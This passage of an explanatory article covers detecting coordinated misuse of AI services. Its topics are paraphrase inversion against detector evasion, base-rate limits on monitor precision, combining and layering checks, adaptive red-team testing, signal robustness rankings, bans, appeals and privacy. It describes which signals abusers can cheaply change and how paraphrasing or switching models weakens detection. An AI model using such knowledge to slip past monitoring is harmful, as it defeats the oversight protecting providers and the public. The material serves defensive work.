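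Language models also produce recurring patterns, some of them common to many models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that models give similar answers to open-ended questions, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced variations on "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". An abuser who changes models may therefore unknowingly keep producing recognisable text.

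A habit that all models share is weak evidence that two messages come from the same campaign, because honest people use the same models. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of comments written by models and 1% of those people write unaided. If a campaign writes all its comments with a model, two of them will both contain the phrase 36% of the time. If 30% of other commenters also use a model, two unrelated comments will both contain it about 3.5% of the time, so finding it in both multiplies the odds that they come from the same campaign by about 10. If 90% of other commenters use a model, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.2. The signal therefore weakens as more honest people write with AI, even if the campaign doesn't change its methods.

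Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, instead used these habits to try to undo the rewriting. They had three small language models paraphrase many Reddit comments, then trained another model to turn each paraphrase back into its original. If paraphrasing models repeatedly make the same kinds of change, the trained model can learn to reverse them.

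They measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Original text | Paraphrasing model | Paraphrase compared with original | One attempt at inversion compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | the three used in training | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Human-written | the three used in training | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Human-written | GPT-4, not used in training | 0.21 | 0.26 |

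The best of 100 attempts came much closer, with scores of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.41, but picking the best one requires the original, which a monitor doesn't have. Human writing was harder to recover, probably because people choose words that a model is unlikely to produce.

The last row helps show whether changing models removes the trace. GPT-4's paraphrases gained as much from inversion as those of the three models used in training, so the inversion model must have learned something that isn't specific to those three. Simply asking a model to undo its own paraphrases hardly worked. GPT-4's best attempts raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.23. None of the paraphrasing models tested is newer than 2024, so a defender would have to check whether the result holds for the much stronger models now in use.

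Detectors of AI-written text often fail after a paraphrase. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a system that checks whether a text looks paraphrased and, if so, tries to recover the original before passing it to the detector. This raised the AUC by an average of 22% across seven detectors and three collections of text. The strongest detector's AUC on Reddit comments rose from 0.77 to 0.89, but one detector's AUC on scientific abstracts fell from 0.81 to 0.77. A system trained on film reviews also helped with scientific abstracts.

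The weak point is deciding which texts to invert. The paraphrase detector scored 0.94 on Reddit comments but only 0.67 on scientific abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When it wrongly flags an honest person's text, the system rewrites that text before judging it. The damage is limited because the inversion model changes human writing much less than it changes paraphrases.

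Inversion might also help a duplicate-based monitor. If two comments are rewrites of one machine-written text, inverting both should bring them closer to that text and so to each other. But a single attempt recovers only part of the wording, and running a language model on every comment takes far more computation than embedding it. Embeddings can often link the two comments anyway. Inversion would make more sense when a defender already has a small group of suspicious texts and wants to know whether they came from one original.

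Rivera Soto and colleagues' system is designed to count human text as human even after a model has paraphrased it, so that people who use AI to polish their own words aren't treated like people who have AI write everything. That distinction matters for public comments, but even a perfect detector of this kind would not solve the FCC's problem, because it would not show whether the person named on a comment agreed to it. A retired nurse may ask a chatbot to write her whole comment and then sign it because she agrees with every word, while a marketing firm may put a stranger's name on a comment that a person wrote by hand.

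## Setting thresholds and testing a monitor against variation

The threshold at which a monitor should act on a signal depends largely on how rare abuse is. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its monitor catches 66% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest. These are roughly the rates Brown and colleagues measured in their harder test, although they calculated recall by campaign rather than by conversation. The monitor then flags 660 abusive conversations and 149,985 innocent ones, so only about 1 flag in 230 is correct.

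Anthropic says its classifier for reasoning extraction has a false positive rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the service would get 9,999 false alarms, and about 1 flag in 16 would be correct. Better recall helps much less. If a monitor caught all 1,000 abusive conversations but still wrongly flagged 1.5% of the rest, about 1 flag in 150 would be correct.

Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from the base rate π, the recall R and the false positive rate F:

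precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half the flags to be correct, F must be about πR. In this example, that is 0.0066%, or one false alarm per 15,000 innocent conversations.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for a small computer network with two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in would have to limit its false alarms to about one event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also looked at research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

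This problem is often hard to see in published tests because they contain so much abuse. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60% of its best detector's alerts would be correct at a "realistic" base rate of 8.1%. If one session in 10,000 were abusive, only about one in 590 of that detector's alerts would be correct.

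A service can raise the base rate of abuse by checking only the riskiest requests, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million conversations involve a risky capability and contain 900 of the 1,000 abusive ones. With the original error rates, about 1 flag in 3.5 would be correct. But innocent users who make risky requests look more like abusers than most users do. If the false positive rate among them were 10%, only about 1 flag in 18 would be correct.

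### Combining signals

Flagging a conversation only when several signals all fire can remove most false alarms. The table covers up to three signals, assuming that each has a recall of 66% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, and that they are independent among both abusive and innocent conversations.

| Rule for flagging | Abusive conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
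|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 660 | 149,985 | 0.4% |
| Both of two signals | 436 | 2,250 | 16% |
| Any two of three signals | 732 | 6,682 | 10% |
| All three signals | 287 | 34 | 89% |

Requiring all three signals makes the flags reliable but misses most of the abuse. Requiring any two catches more abuse than using a single signal, with less than a twentieth of the false alarms.

These gains mostly disappear if the same innocent conversations trigger several signals. For example, a company's long template raises both the shingle similarity and the embedding similarity of its prompts. If half the innocent conversations that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, requiring both still leaves about 75,000 false alarms, and only 1 flag in 173 is correct. Similar wording and a shared payment card would make a better pair, because few innocent users share both with strangers.

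Some systems stop an action if any one of several checks flags it, and these systems catch more when their checks miss different cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with an expected 1.1%. Adding a second judge therefore halved the first one's misses, while adding the rules removed almost 90% of them.

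A check's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it will add to other checks. Yang added rules about cloud services that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. No attacker adapted to the checks in this study, so the rules and judges might not remain nearly independent if someone deliberately varied actions to get past both.

When any single check can raise an alarm, the checks' false alarms also add up. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, so if 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of its flags would be correct, compared with 57% for the single detector.

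### A test that variation can fail

Designers have to test a duplicate-based monitor on campaigns that contributed no messages to the tuning data. If they split messages at random between tuning and testing, near-duplicates from one campaign end up in both sets, and the monitor scores well by recognising messages it has effectively already seen. Abbasi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which random splits inflated AUC by up to 25.8 points out of 100, compared with splits that kept all the data from each task in the same set.

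The test also needs kinds of variation that the designers didn't use for tuning. For example, a monitor tuned on padding and synonyms should be tested on full rewrites and translations. Abbasi and colleagues similarly tested detectors on agents that used unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of an agent's tool calls went to tools in the detectors' training data, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the winner of the standard test would have been a poor choice. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed this, but no detector trained on one benchmark did better than chance on a second one.

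The innocent traffic in a test should contain as much repetition as real innocent traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of difficult innocent sessions, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. The test should include company templates, automated software tests and classes of students with the same assignment, in roughly their real proportions.

Establishing a low false positive rate takes a lot of innocent traffic. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 innocent conversations, its designers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, provided the conversations are independent. If the conversations come from 30 companies that each use one template, the test has covered closer to 30 cases. Recall is similarly uncertain when it is measured on few campaigns. A monitor that catches 33 of 50 campaigns has a measured recall of 66%, but its true recall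 could easily be anywhere from 52% to 78%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine learning defences, says there is no justification for assuming that an attacker doesn't know about the defence. It advises testers to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks and then design attacks for that particular defence. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt. Even skilled testers can't measure whether two safeguards fail together if they almost never get past one of them, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out.

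Bans are awkward to test because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests two separate tests. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and each ban adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester would have been banned 12 times and each replacement account takes three hours, 36 hours are added to the time the attack took.

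The most important results are campaign recall, time to detection and wrongful blocks. Designers need to count the people affected by wrongful blocks as well as the requests, because a thousand blocked requests might mean that a thousand people each lost one answer or that one company lost its whole service. They also have to decide in advance how to count cases that the monitor passes to a human. Yang found that counting such cases as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions.

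The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then gather evidence, have third parties collect or assess some of it, and repeat the assessment regularly. Repetition matters for an abuse monitor because abusers' methods and innocent traffic both change. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks companies to report false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also says current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

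### Ranking signals by the cost of changing them

Security teams have a well-known way to compare signals by how much trouble an attacker has in changing them. Bianco (2014), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, sorts the traces of a computer intrusion into six levels:

| Level, from cheapest to change | Why it costs the attacker little or much |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Any change to the file changes the hash, even by accident |
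| Network addresses | Proxies supply new ones |
| Domain names | A new one needs registration and usually a fee |
| Traces on a network or computer | Useful activity almost always leaves some |
| Tools | A new tool takes time to test and learn |
| Tactics and working methods | The attackers have to retrain |

Bianco describes a team that faced the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how the tool communicated, but one distinctive function deeper in the program stayed the same, and the team learned to detect that function.

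The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the research organisation MITRE, turned this idea into a scoring method called Summiting the Pyramid. It places each part of a detection rule on a grid. The rows run from 1, for values an attacker can easily change, to 5, for behaviour the attack requires. The columns rank data sources by how hard they are to tamper with, from a single application up to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

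The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Suspicious ADFind* scores a rule that detects a program for listing the users and computers on a Windows network. The rule requires both the program's file name and one of several typical commands. An intruder can rename a file in seconds, so the name scores 1. Changing the commands means altering the program's source code, so they score 2. The rule requires both, so it gets the lower score, written as 1K because the data comes from the kernel. Replacing the file name with the original name stored inside the program, which is harder to change, raises the score to 2K. Dropping the name would also work, since the commands are probably distinctive enough alone.

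This scoring shows a drawback of requiring several signals. If a monitor flags only accounts that have both similar prompts and a shared payment card, an abuser can escape by changing whichever is easier to change. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the abuser must change two signals. For a distillation campaign, wording would score near the bottom, payment cards higher, and the total volume of answers higher still.

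A signal that is hard to change may still be a poor one, because innocent activity can also produce it. Every large customer has high volume, for example. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes how the method now scores robustness separately from precision for this reason. The method also counts how many distinct ways of carrying out an attack a set of rules can detect. A monitor that recognised padding and synonyms but missed six other known kinds of variation would score 2 out of 8, however well it did on those two.

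Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend starting with signals that appear no matter how the attacker carries out the technique, then adding exceptions for innocent activity. The exceptions should depend on something the attacker can't easily imitate. If a provider exempts a company's prompts because they contain its template, an abuser can copy the template. An exemption tied to the company's verified account is much harder to exploit.

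### Responding to an uncertain cluster

A monitor doesn't need the same certainty for every response. If p is the probability that an account is abusive, B the benefit of acting against a real abuser and H the harm of doing the same to an innocent user, acting is worthwhile when

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful ban does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a provider needs to be 80% sure that an account is abusive before banning it. Being 5% sure is enough to slow an account down if slowing an innocent one does a twentieth as much harm as slowing an abuser does good.

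| Response | Effect on an abuser | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | none until the reviewer decides | a stranger reads the conversation |
| Slower service | the campaign takes longer or needs more accounts | delays |
| Identity check | every account needs a believable identity | effort and disclosure, or exclusion for people without documents |
| Refusal | loses an answer but learns what the monitor blocks | loses an answer |
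| Ban | loses the account | loses access and possibly unfinished work |

Human review is the most flexible response, but a weak signal produces too many flags to review. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from the single signal with a false positive rate of 1.5% would take about 12,600 hours. At 0.1%, it would take about 890 hours. Review works better for whole clusters, where a reviewer can judge many accounts from a sample, provided the sample is large enough to reveal innocent users mixed in with the campaign.

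Slowing service can help even when the provider hasn't identified the abuse. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a limit on requests per network address cut off several kinds of multi-step probing before the expected attack succeeded. A limit on the whole cluster would also slow a campaign that uses many accounts lightly, but innocent accounts in it would have to share the allowance with the campaign.

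Identity checks add information that a cluster of texts doesn't contain. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a purpose inferred from the conversation is easy to fabricate, whereas verified information about the user is not. Suppose 16% of the flagged accounts are abusive, as in the example with two signals, and 80% of abusive accounts and 10% of innocent ones fail the check. About 60% of the accounts that failed would be abusive. That could justify restricting all of them, but if they were banned instead, about 40% of the users banned would be innocent.

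Clymer and colleagues describe a sequence of responses to a user who keeps making suspicious requests: a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record before anyone reports the user to the authorities. This gives an innocent user time to object before the damage becomes serious. It also gives a campaign time to collect more answers, so if a few answers could do great harm, the provider might start by temporarily suspending the whole cluster.

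### Appeals

An appeal should bring in evidence that the first decision lacked. A reviewer who sees only the similarity score that caused the ban will probably repeat the mistake. A company can show that its template belongs to a real product, and a class of students can ask their teacher to confirm the assignment, but they need to know roughly why they lost access. A notice such as "Your account resembled others" tells them enough to respond without revealing which details the monitor compared.

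Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often a monitor is wrong. Suppose a provider bans 20,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake. If 30% of the wrongly banned users appeal and all of them win, the provider reverses 60 bans, or 0.3%, although the true error rate is 1%. If 5% of the abusers also appeal, their 990 appeals will outnumber the 60 honest ones, and a tired reviewer may start rejecting every appeal. Reviewing a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones, gives a better estimate, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten mistakes.

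### The privacy cost of remembering traffic

A monitor that compares users' messages has to store something about everyone, including the great majority who never do anything wrong. When humans check the flags, they also read many innocent people's conversations, because abuse is rare. With the single signal from the opening example, staff would read 149,985 innocent conversations to find 660 abusive ones. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would spare about 140,000 people that intrusion, which is a reason to prefer a strict threshold even when there are plenty of reviewers.

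Storing fingerprints or embeddings instead of the text limits what a casual reader can learn, but it doesn't make the data anonymous. Anyone with access to the store can guess a message, compute its fingerprint and look for a match. With embeddings, even a rough guess is enough. A provider can reduce the risk by storing account names separately and logging each time staff link them to the fingerprints or embeddings.

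Deleting records sooner protects users and prevents some false alarms, since Brown and colleagues found that old, ambiguous entries kept causing them. But it also makes slow campaigns easier to miss. If related requests arrive five days apart and the monitor needs five of them to trigger a review, it has to keep each request for at least 20 days. One compromise is to delete ordinary traffic within days and keep only entries with a raised suspicion score for longer. Most people in that smaller store will still be innocent, so those entries need an expiry date too.
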